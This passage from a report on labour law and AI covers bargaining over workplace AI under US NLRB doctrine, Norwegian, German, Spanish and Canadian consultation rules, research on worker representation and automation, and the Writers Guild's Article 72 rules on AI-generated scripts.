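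A contract can therefore lawfully guarantee a human role even if the machine can work without one. But the cases concern what a union may seek, and the employers had agreed to these rules. The victory also did not last, because in 1987 the Federal Maritime Commission found that the rules discriminated against shippers in breach of shipping law, and a federal appeals court agreed. Labour law also limits work-preservation claims. Littler's *Two Unions Claim the Same Work* describes a ruling by the full Ninth Circuit that when two unions claim the same job and the Board awards it to one, the other cannot use a work-preservation argument to justify continuing the dispute.

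### Signing the right away

A union can give up its right to bargain over a mandatory subject, usually by accepting a management-rights clause. Since 2019, the National Labor Relations Board has twice changed how specific that clause must be, as control of the Board passed between Republican and Democratic appointees.

For decades the Board asked whether the union had clearly and unmistakably waived its right to bargain over the particular matter. In 2019 it replaced that standard in *MV Transportation*, as the NLRB's *Board Adopts Contract Coverage Standard* announced. Under the new test, called contract coverage, the Board asks whether the employer's action falls within the scope of what the contract lets it do. Littler, a law firm for employers, explains that the contract need not mention the action.

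In December 2024, the Board voted three to one to return to the older standard in a case about surveillance. Endurance Environmental Solutions, a waste hauler, had put video cameras in its 400 trucks without bargaining. According to Morgan Lewis' *NLRB Returns to Clear and Unmistakable Waiver Test* (2024), the company relied on a clause that let it "implement changes in equipment". The Board found those words too general to waive the union's right to bargain over the cameras. In the NLRB's *Board Returns to ‘Clear and Unmistakable Waiver’ Standard*, its chair, Lauren McFerran, said an employer must bargain "unless the union expressly yields its right". Employers often introduce AI through updates, so the choice between the two tests could decide many disputes.

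The Board may overturn *Endurance*. On August 7, 2026, the Senate confirmed a third Republican to the Board, giving Republicans a 3-1 majority. Troutman Pepper Locke's *2026 NLRB Update* (2026) notes that they now have the three votes the Board customarily requires to overturn a major precedent. On August 26, Crystal Carey, the Board's general counsel, who prosecutes its cases, wrote in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (2026) that she would urge the Board to restore *MV Transportation*.

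The new majority overturned its first precedent on September 23, but that precedent concerned discipline for angry outbursts, not waiver (Law360, *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*). In *A New NLRB Majority*, Taft expects contract coverage to return. The Board's existing precedents remain binding until it rules otherwise, as Jackson Lewis, another employers' firm, advised its clients.

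Under the stricter *Endurance* standard, an employer that loses at the Board over a vaguely worded clause could still win on appeal. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. applies contract coverage, as do three other federal appeals courts, and the act lets an employer appeal a Board order to the Washington court wherever the dispute arose.

### What survives when the contract expires

When a contract expires, the law requires the employer to keep most of its terms on pay and conditions in place until the two sides sign a new contract or reach an impasse. A notice period for new technology would normally continue, but a human-role guarantee is less certain to. If the Board classed the choice of machine as a decision for management alone, the guarantee would cover a permissive subject, and the employer could drop it when the contract expired.

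An employer's duty to arbitrate usually ends with the contract, because it has to arbitrate only what it has agreed to. The leading case, *Litton Financial Printing v. NLRB* (1991), also arose from a change of technology. About a year after its contract expired, a California printing plant stopped using one of its two printing processes and laid off ten people, including some of its most senior workers. The union wanted an arbitrator to apply the old contract's seniority rule. The Supreme Court ruled five to four against the union, because the layoffs came after the contract expired and the seniority rule had not given the workers a permanent right. An arbitrator can still hear a dispute that arose while the contract was in force.

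After a contract expires, a union that believes the employer has broken a surviving AI clause must generally go to the Labor Board, which can be slow. The Board had no quorum for most of 2025, and Carey reported that its staff had cleared 9,247 of the cases pending in January 2026, more than half of the regional backlog. But the union's promise not to strike normally ends with the contract, so the union may have more bargaining power than before.

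When a contract expires, the employer usually also loses its management-rights clause, unless the contract says otherwise. The employer may then argue that it has always changed software without asking and is only continuing that practice. Two Board rulings from 2023, *Wendt* and *Tecnocap*, narrowed that argument. Blank Rome (2026) summarises *Wendt* as limiting an employer's reliance on past practice while it negotiates a first contract. Carey wants to overturn both rulings because, she writes, they delay contracts. She also opposes *Valley Hospital*, a 2022 ruling that requires employers to keep deducting union dues from pay after a contract expires. Without those deductions, a union could run short of money while it tries to win its AI terms again.

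### Forty support workers and an AI agent

Suppose a software company employs 40 unionised people to answer customers, each costing $60,000 a year in pay and benefits. It plans to replace them with an AI agent, a program that handles each request without human help. The workers' union contract has two years left.

If the contract has no relevant clause, the company must bargain over the effects, but whether it must also bargain over the decision is unsettled. The union would cite *Fibreboard* and argue that the company is buying a cheaper way to answer the same questions from the same customers. The company would reply that it is investing capital in a different kind of service, available at any hour, and that no pay cut could make workers as cheap as the AI agent. The union's argument looks stronger if an outside vendor runs the agent as a service, since that is close to contracting out.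 If the company builds the agent itself and redesigns its product around it, the decision looks more like a change in the business.

If the company only had to bargain over effects and failed to do so, the minimum award of two weeks' pay would total roughly $92,000 for the whole team, treating the $60,000 as pay, compared with the $2.4 million annual payroll it is eliminating. If it should have bargained over the decision, the Board could order it to restore the jobs. Proskauer (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Board ordered a volunteer ambulance squad to restore positions it had unlawfully eliminated and to reinstate the workers with back pay. But even a company that had to bargain over the decision could switch the agent on after reaching an impasse.

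The contract might also have a management-rights clause that lets the company "change equipment and methods". Under *Endurance*, those words probably do not waive bargaining over replacing an entire team, so the company is in roughly the same position as it would be without the clause. Under contract coverage, they probably do. The Washington appeals court also presumes that a clause covering a decision covers its effects, so the company might not have to discuss severance unless the contract dealt with it separately. A clause allowing the company to "replace any bargaining-unit work with automated systems" would waive bargaining over the decision under either test, though under *Endurance* the union could still bargain over the effects.

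If the contract has a notice-and-bargain clause, the union does not have to show that AI is a mandatory subject of bargaining, because the company has already promised to negotiate. Suppose the clause requires 60 days' notice and good-faith talks before the company introduces any AI system that affects the team's work. The plan to install the agent triggers the clause. If the company goes ahead without notice, the union can take the breach to an arbitrator, as Politico's journalists did with their AI clause. Depending on the contract, the arbitrator might order the company to suspend the agent and negotiate, or might award only money. The union can enforce the clause in arbitration for the two years left on the contract.

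Once management has given notice and bargained, it can still decide whether to use the agent. The union would need a human-role guarantee to keep people answering customers. The company could not withdraw a guarantee on working conditions mid-contract without the union's consent, however long it negotiated. The Board applies that rule strictly. On February 24, 2026, it ruled against GE Appliances for raising some workers' contractual pay without their union's agreement (summarised in NLRB, 2026).

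### The argument over unilateral control

Employers argue that they need to act quickly. Blackmun accepted this in 1981, writing that management may need speed, flexibility and secrecy, and that a union could use bargaining to delay a decision. A company that must disclose its plans months ahead may alert its competitors, most of which have no union and can install the same system at once. Companies may also invest less if they expect the union to demand part of the savings after they have paid for the technology. In an emailed statement in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Rob Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation said that union efforts to limit AI "will only lead to slower wage and economic growth". He wanted unions to press Congress for better programs for displaced workers instead.

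Atkinson's objection is stronger against a ban on AI than against a duty to discuss it. An employer that bargains in good faith can still go ahead, so the duty mainly causes delay, plus whatever the employer chooses to concede. Delay matters when a better model arrives every few months, but the West Coast employers obtained both containers and robots through bargaining. They did so at a high price, and in an industry where a strike would have cost them far more than it would cost most companies.

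In the same article Seth Harris, who was acting labor secretary under President Obama, defended bargaining over AI while its effects on jobs are still uncertain. Once a company has dismissed its support team and rebuilt its systems around the agent, an order to negotiate can do little. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, lists stronger bargaining rights first among its principles for AI. Unions also argue that workers can spot system faults that managers miss. This seems plausible for a support team, which knows the requests that don't fit the script, but it supports consulting workers more than it supports letting them block the purchase.

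### Proposals to change the law

In the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published on November 30, 2026, Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders call on Congress to strengthen unions through bills such as the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act. The institute is a research group with close ties to the labour movement, and the AFL-CIO's technology institute is one of its partners in the series. The PRO Act would make it easier to form a union and introduce fines for employers that break labour law. Those employers now generally have to do no more than compensate workers for their losses, and Steffens, a former union officer, told a House committee that the penalties are weak. The act would help more workers get a contract, but it would not by itself make AI a mandatory subject of bargaining.

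A narrower bill, the Faster Labor Contracts Act, has moved further in Congress. It passed the House on June 9, 2026 with support from both parties. According to Troutman Pepper Locke, a new union and its employer would have to start talks within 10 days of the union's request and go to mediation after 90 days without a deal. If mediation failed, they would go to binding arbitration. An arbitrator could then write AI terms into a first contract over the employer's objection, which no one can do under current private-sector law. The bill's prospects in the Senate are uncertain.

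The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* also backs the Public Service Freedom to Negotiate Act, for government workers, and suggests sectoral bargaining, in which unions and employers set terms for an entire industry. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* also argues for sectoral bargaining, and for industry boards that set standards. Industry-wide terms would partly answer the objection about competition, since a company's domestic rivals would face the same limits on AI. But sectoral bargaining would require a much larger change to American labour law, which is built around bargaining with individual employers.

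The institute's most direct proposal is for Congress to clarify that workers have a right to bargain about AI. States have passed AI laws, but federal law largely prevents them from changing the duty to bargain in the private sector. A federal amendment could settle whether the software company must negotiate with its 40 support workers before it replaces them. Unless the amendment also changed the rule on impasse, the company could still install the agent after talks failed.

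## Europe and Canada, from 1975: a legal right to be heard before a system arrives

An American employer that has to bargain over new software can still install it once talks reach an impasse. To install software that can monitor staff, a German employer needs the consent of its works council, an elected body of employees, or a ruling from a committee with a neutral chair. Few other countries go that far. Norway's unions have a right to information and discussion, while Canadian federal law can let a union reopen its contract when the employer plans a new system. Norway's rules were the first to cover computers, and they came out of a union research project.

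### Norway's data representatives

In the early 1970s the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union hired Kristen Nygaard to find out what computers would do to its members' jobs. Nygaard, a researcher at the Norwegian Computing Center, had co-invented Simula, the first object-oriented programming language, and knew how managers used such tools to plan factory work. He and his colleague Olav Terje Bergo had planned to write reports for the union, but they soon decided that reports would be of little use to the local branches. They instead defined the project's results as anything the branches themselves did to gain influence over the machines. Members used textbooks written for them to study the planning systems in their own plants, and drew up demands.

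Some branches then negotiated local "data agreements". In 1975 LO, the main Norwegian union confederation, and the national employers' federation signed a national framework agreement. It required management to tell employees' representatives about a planned computer system early enough for their views to matter, and in language that people without technical training could follow. The representatives could see the system's documentation, and employees could elect one of their colleagues as a data representative, who specialised in these systems and was trained for the role.

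A data representative might read the specification for a production-planning system, ask what it would record about each machinist, and sit in the project group that adapted it to the plant. Scandinavian researchers later found that some representatives became so absorbed in technical detail that they lost touch with the members they spoke for, and that they tended to have more influence over screens and routines than over whether the company bought the system.

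The agreement applied to any computer system that affected employees' work, however autonomous, but it gave the union no veto. An employer could go ahead once it had provided information and held discussions. If it skipped those steps, the union could raise the matter through the national organisations. The framework has no expiry date of its own because the two sides made it part of the basic agreement that they renegotiate every few years, and it has remained there. Parliament added a statutory version in 1977 through the Work Environment Act, which gave employees a right to information about the systems used to plan their work and a part in designing them.

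### Germany's veto over monitoring

Germany's Works Constitution Act of 1972 gives works councils a stronger right over a narrower class of systems. Under section 87(1) no. 6, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technical devices meant to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long read "meant to" as "able to", whatever the employer intends. Most workplace software records who did what and when, so under this reading most of it needs the council's agreement.

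Suppose an insurer wants an AI tool that drafts decisions on claims and logs how often each clerk accepts the draft. The insurer must inform the council while it is still planning the tool, and since 2021 the act has expressly mentioned AI in that duty. If the council wants an expert to examine the tool, it would ordinarily have to show that it needs one, but the 2021 amendments take the need as given when a council has to assess AI. The council and the insurer must still agree on the expert and the fee, which the insurer pays.

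The employer and the works council then negotiate a binding contract called a works agreement. It might let the insurer use the logs to find faults in the tool but not to rank or discipline clerks, and set a date for deleting the logs. A council cannot call a strike. If the talks fail, either side can take the dispute to a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, who votes if the members are deadlocked. The committee's decision takes the place of an agreement. A labour court can overturn the decision if the committee exceeded its discretion, but the court does not set new terms itself.

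This amounts to interest arbitration over a single system. The committee can allow the tool over the council's objections, so the council can block it only until the chair has heard the case. In the meantime the insurer may not use the tool. If it does, the council can ask a court to order the tool switched off, which is a much stronger remedy than two weeks' back pay.

A Hamburg case showed one limit of this power. A medical-technology company let its employees use ChatGPT in their browsers through private accounts, and issued guidelines that required them to label work done with AI. The group works council sought an urgent order to stop this. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused, because the company could not see into the private accounts and so could not use them to monitor anyone. The court also treated the guidelines as instructions on how to do the work, which an employer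 may issue without the council's consent. This was a first-instance ruling on an unusual arrangement, and a company licence with logs open to managers would probably have needed the council's consent. The chatbot would have been the same under either arrangement, and its potential effect on employees' jobs had no bearing on the council's veto.

The act gives the council less power over displacement. In companies with more than 20 employees, an employer that introduces fundamentally new working methods, with serious disadvantages for staff, must negotiate with the council over whether and how to make the change, but no one can force it to give way on either question. The council can take the question of compensation to the conciliation committee, which can impose a "social plan" of severance pay and other help. If the insurer's tool settled claims without clerks, the council's veto would cover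 little because few clerks would be left to monitor, and its main enforceable claim would be for money.

### Disclosure in Spain and a Danish platform

Spanish law gives employee representatives a right to information about algorithms but no veto over them. A 2021 law, best known for making delivery riders employees, also amended the Workers' Statute. Companies of every kind must now tell the works council the parameters, rules and instructions behind any algorithm or AI system that affects decisions on working conditions, hiring or keeping a job. The duty does not depend on a union contract and has no end date. Withholding the information is a serious infringement, normally fined €751 to €7,500, which is a trivial amount for a large company.

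Unions can use the information they receive when they bargain. In December 2021 Just Eat's Spanish delivery company signed an agreement with the two largest union confederations, CCOO and UGT, that set out a procedure for using the new right. The company discloses the data and rules its algorithm uses to organise the riders' work. A joint committee on the algorithm receives that information and can raise problems, and the company must have people supervise the system. The riders' representatives can question how the app allocates orders, but a dispatcher does not have to approve each order.

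Spain's national agreement for banks, also from 2021, has a firmer term that gives employees the right not to face decisions based solely on automated variables, except where the law allows such decisions. Employees can also ask for a person to intervene when they disagree. The term guarantees a human role only in decisions about employees, so a bank can still let software approve a customer's loan.

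The Danish cleaning platform Hilfr reached a similar result without a disclosure statute. In 2018 it signed one of the world's first collective agreements for platform work, with the union 3F. Their 2024 agreement added terms on transparency and human oversight of the algorithms that manage the cleaners. Denmark leaves most such matters to bargaining, so these protections depend on the employer's willingness to sign, and many platforms are unwilling.

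European Union law supports rights of this kind in general terms. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points to the articles of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights on information, consultation, collective bargaining and fair working conditions, but adds that the charter does not let workers bring a claim over every private business decision. They need a national law or an agreement for that. Marciniak also notes that when an employer rents a proprietary system, both the employer and the workers' representatives may be unable to inspect how it works. A right to information from the employer then gives workers only what the vendor has told the employer.

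### Canada: 120 days and a chance to reopen the contract

Canada's federal labour law covers industries such as banking, telecoms, railways and airlines. Its rules on new technology date from 1972, and employers fought the bill that introduced them. Under the Government of Canada's *Canada Labour Code* (1985), an employer with a union contract must give at least 120 days' written notice of a technological change likely to affect the job security or employment conditions of a significant number of employees. The notice must state how many employees the change is likely to affect, and how. If the union asks, the employer must also give its reasons and name the employees likely to be affected first.

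The union then has 30 days to ask the Canada Industrial Relations Board for permission to reopen the contract. It must convince the board that the change is likely to substantially harm a significant number of its members. Once the union applies, the employer may not introduce the system until the board refuses permission, the two sides reach a deal, or they complete the bargaining steps required before a strike.

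Suppose a telephone company gives notice on March 1 that an AI agent will replace 300 billing clerks on July 1. The union applies in time, and on June 1 the board lets it reopen the contract. The parties have up to 20 days to begin talks. If the talks fail, conciliation can take 60 days and a cooling-off period another 21, so the company might have to wait until mid-September. The union could then strike after 72 hours' notice, although Canadian law normally forbids strikes while a contract is in force. The company could also start using the agent then. The law would have delayed the company by about ten weeks and given the clerks a chance to strike while the company still needed their work.

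If the company had given no notice, the board could halt the change for up to 120 days, reinstate any displaced clerks, and award them their lost pay. But the code defines technological change as the introduction of equipment or material "of a different nature or kind than that previously utilized", together with changes in operations that follow directly from it. If the agent arrived as an update to existing billing software, the company could argue that it had not introduced anything of a different kind.

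A contract can also override these rights. They do not apply if the employer gave notice before the contract was signed, or if the contract has its own procedure for settling such matters during its term. The parties can also agree to exclude them if the contract includes some help for affected employees, though the code does not specify how much. The notice rights are therefore a default that the union can trade away, much as an American union can waive its right to bargain.

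The early record was poor. Peirce (1987), in *Collective Bargaining Over Technological Change in Canada*, analysed about 1,000 agreements, mostly covering 500 or more workers, and reviewed the cases that unions had brought under the federal law and similar laws in British Columbia, Manitoba and Saskatchewan. Outside British Columbia, where they had some success, the unions had mostly failed, partly because the boards defined technological change very narrowly. Clauses on technological change had also not become much more common since the laws passed. The recession of the early 1980s weakened unions too, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the laws. The result is still disappointing, because a law that lets employers replace its rules with a contract clause should have led to more clauses.

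The clauses that did exist often required employers to compensate displaced workers. Peirce describes a 1969 railway agreement in Quebec under which an employee on layoff with at least three years' service could leave with half a week's basic pay for each year worked, or ten weeks' pay after twenty years.

Disputes over the definition have continued under newer statutes. Saskatchewan's law now covers organisational as well as technological change, but MLT Aikins' *Saskatchewan Labour Relations Board* describes an employer that denied its Regina plant closure was either. The employer bargained anyway, reached no deal, and shut the plant 86 days after the union's notice to bargain. The union filed a complaint in response.

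Unifor, Canada's largest private-sector union, wants federal law to keep applying to a system after an employer introduces it. Its submission, *Employment and Social Development Canada’s consultation on modernizing the federal labour relations* (2026), proposed that employers use an AI tool only for its stated purpose, and disclose and consult again before expanding its use. This would close much of the gap in the law's coverage of updates. Unifor also wanted a ban on replacing people with automated systems in decisions on discipline and dismissal. The government's consultation had treated AI mainly as a training issue, which Unifor called too narrow. The union also complained that the federal board cannot respond quickly when an employer bargains in bad faith. The 120-day notice period protects workers less if the board rules after it has ended.

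### Ontario's arbitrators leave AI to an older clause

Most Canadian workers are covered by provincial law, and Ontario, the most populous province, has no equivalent to the federal rules. Blair (2025), in *(Organized) work and Industry 4.0*, argues that Ontario should add those rules to its Labour Relations Act and require bargaining over technological change unless a contract provides otherwise. Peirce's findings suggest that it would be a mistake to copy the federal definition of technological change as well. For now, Ontario unions have to negotiate the right to be notified about AI in each contract.

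The Ontario Public Service Employees Union (OPSEU) sought a contract clause requiring hospitals to notify it whenever they anticipated using AI. It was bargaining for 14,000 hospital staff in allied health and paramedical jobs. Ontario sends unresolved hospital contracts to interest arbitration, so OPSEU asked the arbitrators for the clause. On August 17, 2026, a three-member board chaired by Colin Johnston refused, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). The board held that the contract's existing article on technological change was broad enough to cover AI-related changes.

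OPSEU did not get the clause, but if one of the 57 hospitals claims that a diagnostic program is not a technological change, the union can quote the award in a grievance. The clause would have applied earlier, when a hospital merely anticipated using AI. That may be months before a change, when the union would have the best chance to influence the choice of system. The hospitals still decide whether to use it. The contract expires on March 31, 2027, so OPSEU can soon ask for the clause again.

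The award also gives Americans reason to doubt that arbitrators will write AI terms into first contracts under the Faster Labor Contracts Act. Interest arbitrators generally try to reproduce the deal the parties would have reached themselves, and they tend to avoid new kinds of clauses. A union that has not yet won AI language in bargaining may therefore find it hard to get from an arbitrator.

Staff at the University of Toronto, who could strike, did somewhat better that autumn. *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI* (Wexler, 2026) reports that more than 6,100 of them were ready to strike over job security after the university announced that it would save $20 million by not replacing people who left. The last-minute settlement included more job protection and a letter of intent on AI. The letter provides for human judgement in reviewing employment decisions, protection of employees'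 data, training, and monitoring of AI's effects on administrative work. Feyisama Adara, one of the union's negotiators, called it "the first point on the board". It does not stop the university from giving administrative work to chatbots or agents.

Employers often argue that it is too soon to write terms on AI. *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026) quotes Crystal Braunwarth, who co-chairs the AI committee of the British Columbia Federation of Labour, as saying that employers have been "flat out refusing to bargain AI language" on the grounds that no one yet knows what AI is and it moves too fast. Member unions have reported this argument in talks for dockworkers, health workers and teachers. The objection is fair when applied to a detailed list of banned products, which would be out of date within months, but weak when applied to a notice clause, which only needs to define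 what counts as a change. The film crews in Braunwarth's union already have a contract that defines AI.

### Does representation slow automation?

Consultation rights do not appear to hold back the use of machines. In *Robots and Worker Voice* (2020), the economists Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini used survey data on more than 20,000 establishments in 28 European countries to compare workplaces with and without a representative body such as a works council. After allowing for differences in size, industry and country, they found that workplaces with such a body were more likely to use robots, and also more likely to use software for data analysis.

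This is a correlation, and it could arise in several ways. Representatives may make automation easier by negotiating retraining and reassuring staff. They may raise wages, which gives firms more reason to buy robots. Workers may instead elect representatives because they expect robots to arrive. Profitable, well-managed firms may also be more likely to have both representatives and robots.

*Contested Transparency* (2023), a later study by the same three economists and Stefano Dughera, came closer to showing cause and effect. It looked at digital monitoring, the technology over which representatives often have the strongest rights. Many European countries grant or strengthen a right to representation once a workplace reaches a certain number of employees. Establishments just above and just below that number should be otherwise similar, so a sharp difference between them is probably due to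 representation. Those just above were more likely to use digital monitoring. The paper suggests that workers resist monitoring less when representatives can prevent its abuse. The result applies only to establishments near the thresholds, and it could mislead if other employment rules take effect at the same size.

The German evidence is less uniform. In *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (2019), Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes analysed a 2016 survey of German establishments. Other things being equal, workplaces with councils had less digital technology overall, but councils were associated with more of it where many employees did physically demanding work. This pattern fits councils that welcome technology that reduces physical strain and are warier of other technology, though the study could not show that the councils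 caused it.

The cleanest test of the effect on investment concerns a different right, seats for workers on company boards. Germany abolished the requirement to have such seats for stock corporations founded after August 1994 but kept it for older ones. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared firms founded shortly before and after the change. Board seats did not reduce investment and, if anything, increased it. The finding weakens the general claim that giving workers a say deters investment, though a board seat is not a veto over software.

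On balance, the research gives little support to the idea that consultation rights keep technology out of European workplaces, as some people feared and others hoped. None of these studies measured whether a person still approved what the machine did, so representation could have changed how employers used the technology without changing how much they bought. Some people can also lose out even when the total number of jobs holds steady. German research that Marciniak cites found that robots displaced manufacturing work without a comparable fall in total local employment, partly because fewer young people entered the industry. The people who lost out were those who had not yet been hired, as on the Pacific docks.

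### Rights that last and rights that bite

A statute lasts until it is repealed, and it can also keep agreements made under it in force after they expire. When a German works agreement on monitoring expires, its terms normally still apply until the two sides or the conciliation committee replace them. In an American union contract, a guarantee of a human role is not assured of continuing once the contract ends.

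Bargained rights can last too. Norway's framework is half a century old and has survived every renegotiation, probably because it places little burden on employers and is part of a national agreement that neither side wants to lose. Canada's notice law is slightly older and has remained in force as union contracts have expired, but its definition of technological change still refers to "equipment or material". A legislature may leave a rule in place for decades without updating it, whereas unions and employers must revisit their contract every few years.

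The statutes also do not cover everyone they seem to. In Canada, the notice goes only to a union with a contract, and German workers have to elect a works council before they can refuse anything. Most German workplaces, especially small ones, have no works council.

When these rules require a person, they nearly always do so for decisions about employees. The Spanish bank clause, the Toronto letter and Unifor's proposal on dismissals all keep a human involved in personnel decisions. Germany's veto depends on whether a system can monitor staff, and its social plans compensate workers the system replaces. A manufacturer could comply with all of these rules while running its production line at night with nobody in the building.

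## Screenwriters, 2023 to 2026: AI may assist, but it cannot be the writer

Unlike most of the European and Canadian rules, the contract for American film and television writers covers the work itself. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), two allied unions that bargain together, negotiates it with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the studios and streaming services. Article 72 of the contract has barred software from being a writer since September 2023. A studio may still generate a script with software, but may not use it to justify paying or crediting a human writer less.

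### What the guild asked for and what it got

In March 2023 the guild floated a proposal to let writers use AI tools, The Verge reported, citing Variety. AI output would count as neither "literary material" nor "source material", two categories used in setting pay and credit. Literary material is what writers produce under the contract, such as stories and screenplays. Source material is an existing work, such as a novel, that a script adapts.

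By May 1, the day before the strike, the union's demand appeared stricter. In a table of where the talks stood, WGA (2023) asked that AI not write or rewrite literary material or serve as source material, and that nobody train AI on scripts the contract covers. This wording may have been shorthand for the March proposal plus a ban on training. The studios rejected the demand and offered annual meetings about advances in technology.

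AMPTP (2023) replied on May 4 that AI needed much more discussion, and that the contract already excluded any "corporate or impersonal purveyor" of literary material from its definition of a writer. Software therefore could not receive a writing credit. But the definition did not settle how an AI draft would affect a human writer's fee. Writers already earned a lower minimum for adapting a novel than for inventing a story, so a studio could have tried to pay the lower rate by treating an AI draft like a novel.

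In August the studios promised that writers "will not be disadvantaged" if AI wrote part of a script, according to ABC News' *Writers Guild sharply rebukes latest offer from Hollywood studios* (2023). The guild rejected the whole package 113 days into the strike. The two sides reached a tentative agreement on September 24 (Akin Gump, *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*), and DLA Piper (2023) told clients that writers could return to work from September 27. The strike had lasted 148 days. Actors were still on strike, partly over digital copies of themselves.

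The guild won terms close to its March proposal, with firmer rules on pay and a duty of disclosure, but no ban on AI training. Its summary, reprinted in *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers' Agreement Says About the Use of AI in Screenwriting* (2023), overstates the contract's limits on AI by saying that "AI can't write or rewrite literary material". The contract lets studios use AI to write anything they want, but the result doesn't count as literary material.

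### Article 72, term by term

The memorandum that ended the strike, WGA (2023), defines generative AI roughly as software that learns patterns from data and produces content. The definition excludes older tools, such as those for visual effects. Under the memorandum, neither kind of software is a writer, because neither is a person, and the text they produce is not literary material.

The rules on pay and credit apply when a company gives a writer AI-produced text that no one has yet published or exploited, and instructs the writer to base a script on it. The company must disclose that AI produced the text. It may not count the text as assigned material, which would lower the writer's fee, or as source material, which would affect the credit. It also may not use the text to deny the writer "separated rights", which the writer of an original story keeps and which include payment for sequels.

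A studio could try to get around this by publishing an AI story as an e-book and then assigning it as an existing work. The companies therefore promised not to publish or exploit AI text "for the purposes of evading this provision". The guild would have to prove that purpose, which would be easier if the e-book had few buyers than if it had many.

The disclosure duty looks narrower than the guild tells its members. WGA's guide *Writers and Artificial Intelligence* lists AI-generated notes among the things an employer must disclose. The contract ties the duty to an instruction to use the AI text as the basis for writing, so an employer may not have to disclose that an executive's comments on a finished draft were written by AI. An arbitrator would start from the contract rather than the guide.

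Writers may use AI if the company consents and they follow its policies. The company can refuse, for instance because AI text might weaken its copyright. It may not require a writer, as a condition of employment, to use a program that generates script text, though it may require a plagiarism checker. This rule protects writers from an explicit order to use AI, but it does much less for a freelancer who declines to use it and loses the next job to someone faster.

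When a writer uses AI with consent, the script counts as literary material. Article 72 sets no minimum share of human writing, so a writer could prompt a model for a full draft, tidy the dialogue and still be paid as the script's writer. The writer decides what to keep, but the contract does not specify how carefully she must read the model's draft.

The two sides did not settle whether companies may train AI on writers' scripts. Each reserved its legal rights, and the article leaves the guild free to claim that training AI on certain scripts infringes rights that their writers kept. Studios usually own the copyright in scripts they commission, so this may be a narrow claim. The companies also agreed to meet the guild at least twice a year, if it asks, to discuss their use of AI, though they can insist on confidentiality.

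### A studio generates a draft and hires a writer to revise it

Article 72 includes a worked example in which a studio generates a complete screenplay with AI and hires a writer to rewrite it. The film costs at least $5 million, which makes it high-budget under the contract.

The studio owes her at least $126,899, which is the $103,822 minimum for a screenplay plus $23,077 because she started without assigned material. AMPTP's *2026 WGA Basic Agreement Wage Rate Tables* (2026) lists both amounts, which apply until May 1, 2027. WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026) gives the same total for an original screenplay without a treatment (a prose outline).

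| Minimum fee to May 1, 2027 | High-budget film | Low-budget film |
|---|---|---|
| Revising an AI draft under Article 72 | $126,899 | $61,990 |
| Ordinary rewrite | $46,152 | $30,273 |
| "Page-one" rewrite, replacing substantially all of a script | $57,500 | $31,500 |

The AI draft does not count toward writing credit. If the studio later hires a second writer to revise her version, it owes him the ordinary rewrite fee, and the guild considers her screenplay when deciding how they share the credit. Credit brings income after release because the credited writers of a cinema film share 1.2% of the distributor's gross receipts from television and streaming. On $10 million of those receipts, they would divide $120,000.

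Without Article 72, the studio could have called her job a rewrite and offered $46,152, which is $80,747 less. The page-one fee would have been slightly higher, but the guild won it only in 2026, and it applies only if the writer's own contract uses that term. She might have argued that a script no one wrote cannot be an assigned script, but she would have had to win that argument in arbitration. The sequel payments and other separated rights would also have been in doubt.

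In television, the credit rule also protected residuals, the payments writers receive when a programme is shown again. If an AI story had counted as source material, the writer could have received a "Teleplay by" credit instead of "Written by". Before the 2026 contract, a writer with that credit received about two-thirds of the full fixed residual, according to the WGA. For an hour-long episode on a large streaming service, the guild puts the first-year amounts at $23,216 for "Teleplay by" and $33,514 for "Written by". The 2026 contract removed the difference where nobody else has a story credit, so the rule now matters less for residuals.

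At the minimum rates, an AI draft therefore saves the studio time but no money on the first human writer. The rule has less effect on established writers, who negotiate fees well above the minimum, because a studio with an AI draft can offer them less without breaching the contract. The rule may also entitle a writer who revises an AI draft to more work. WGA's *The Writers’ Deal Hub* explains that the contract guarantees a further paid rewrite to anyone hired for a first draft at 225% of the minimum or less. The examples in Article 72 do not settle whether revising an AI draft counts as writing a first draft, though the guild tells members that the company must treat them as the first writer.

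If a studio hid the AI draft and paid only the rewrite fee, a successful grievance would probably require it to pay the missing $80,747 and correct the credit. The contract charges 1.5% interest a month on late payments, which is about $1,200 a month on that sum. Article 72 has no separate fine, so a studio that is caught pays only a little more than one that obeys. No one can file a grievance until the writer suspects that the draft came from AI.

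### A script that no writer touched

A studio might also film the AI draft as it stands, without giving it to a writer. Article 72 does not expressly forbid this, and its pay and credit rules apply only when a company gives AI text to a writer.

The guild's best argument would rest on the promise not to exploit AI text to evade the provision. The guild could say that filming an AI script exploits the text and avoids the fee owed to a writer. The studio could answer that the provision sets terms for writers who receive AI drafts, so a studio that hires no writer owes no fee to evade. The studio's reading fits the wording better, though an arbitrator might be reluctant to let a studio escape the article by leaving out the writer altogether.

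The guild could also cite *Fibreboard* to demand bargaining before a studio replaces writers with software. But studios hire screenwriters film by film, so a studio that uses software may not be replacing any current employee.

Copyright is a more practical restraint. The AMPTP said in its May 2023 statement that AI material cannot be copyrighted, and Article 72 lets a studio reject AI use for that reason. If the AMPTP is right, a rival could copy the dialogue of an unrevised AI script. A studio would be taking that legal risk, and an artistic one, to save $126,899, which is about 2.5% of a $5 million budget and a far smaller share of a big one. For a cheap film that needs to earn only a modest sum quickly, the contract makes it tempting to use an AI draft unrevised, because revising it costs as much as commissioning an original script, while using it unchanged costs nothing in writers' fees.

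### Television's minimum staff

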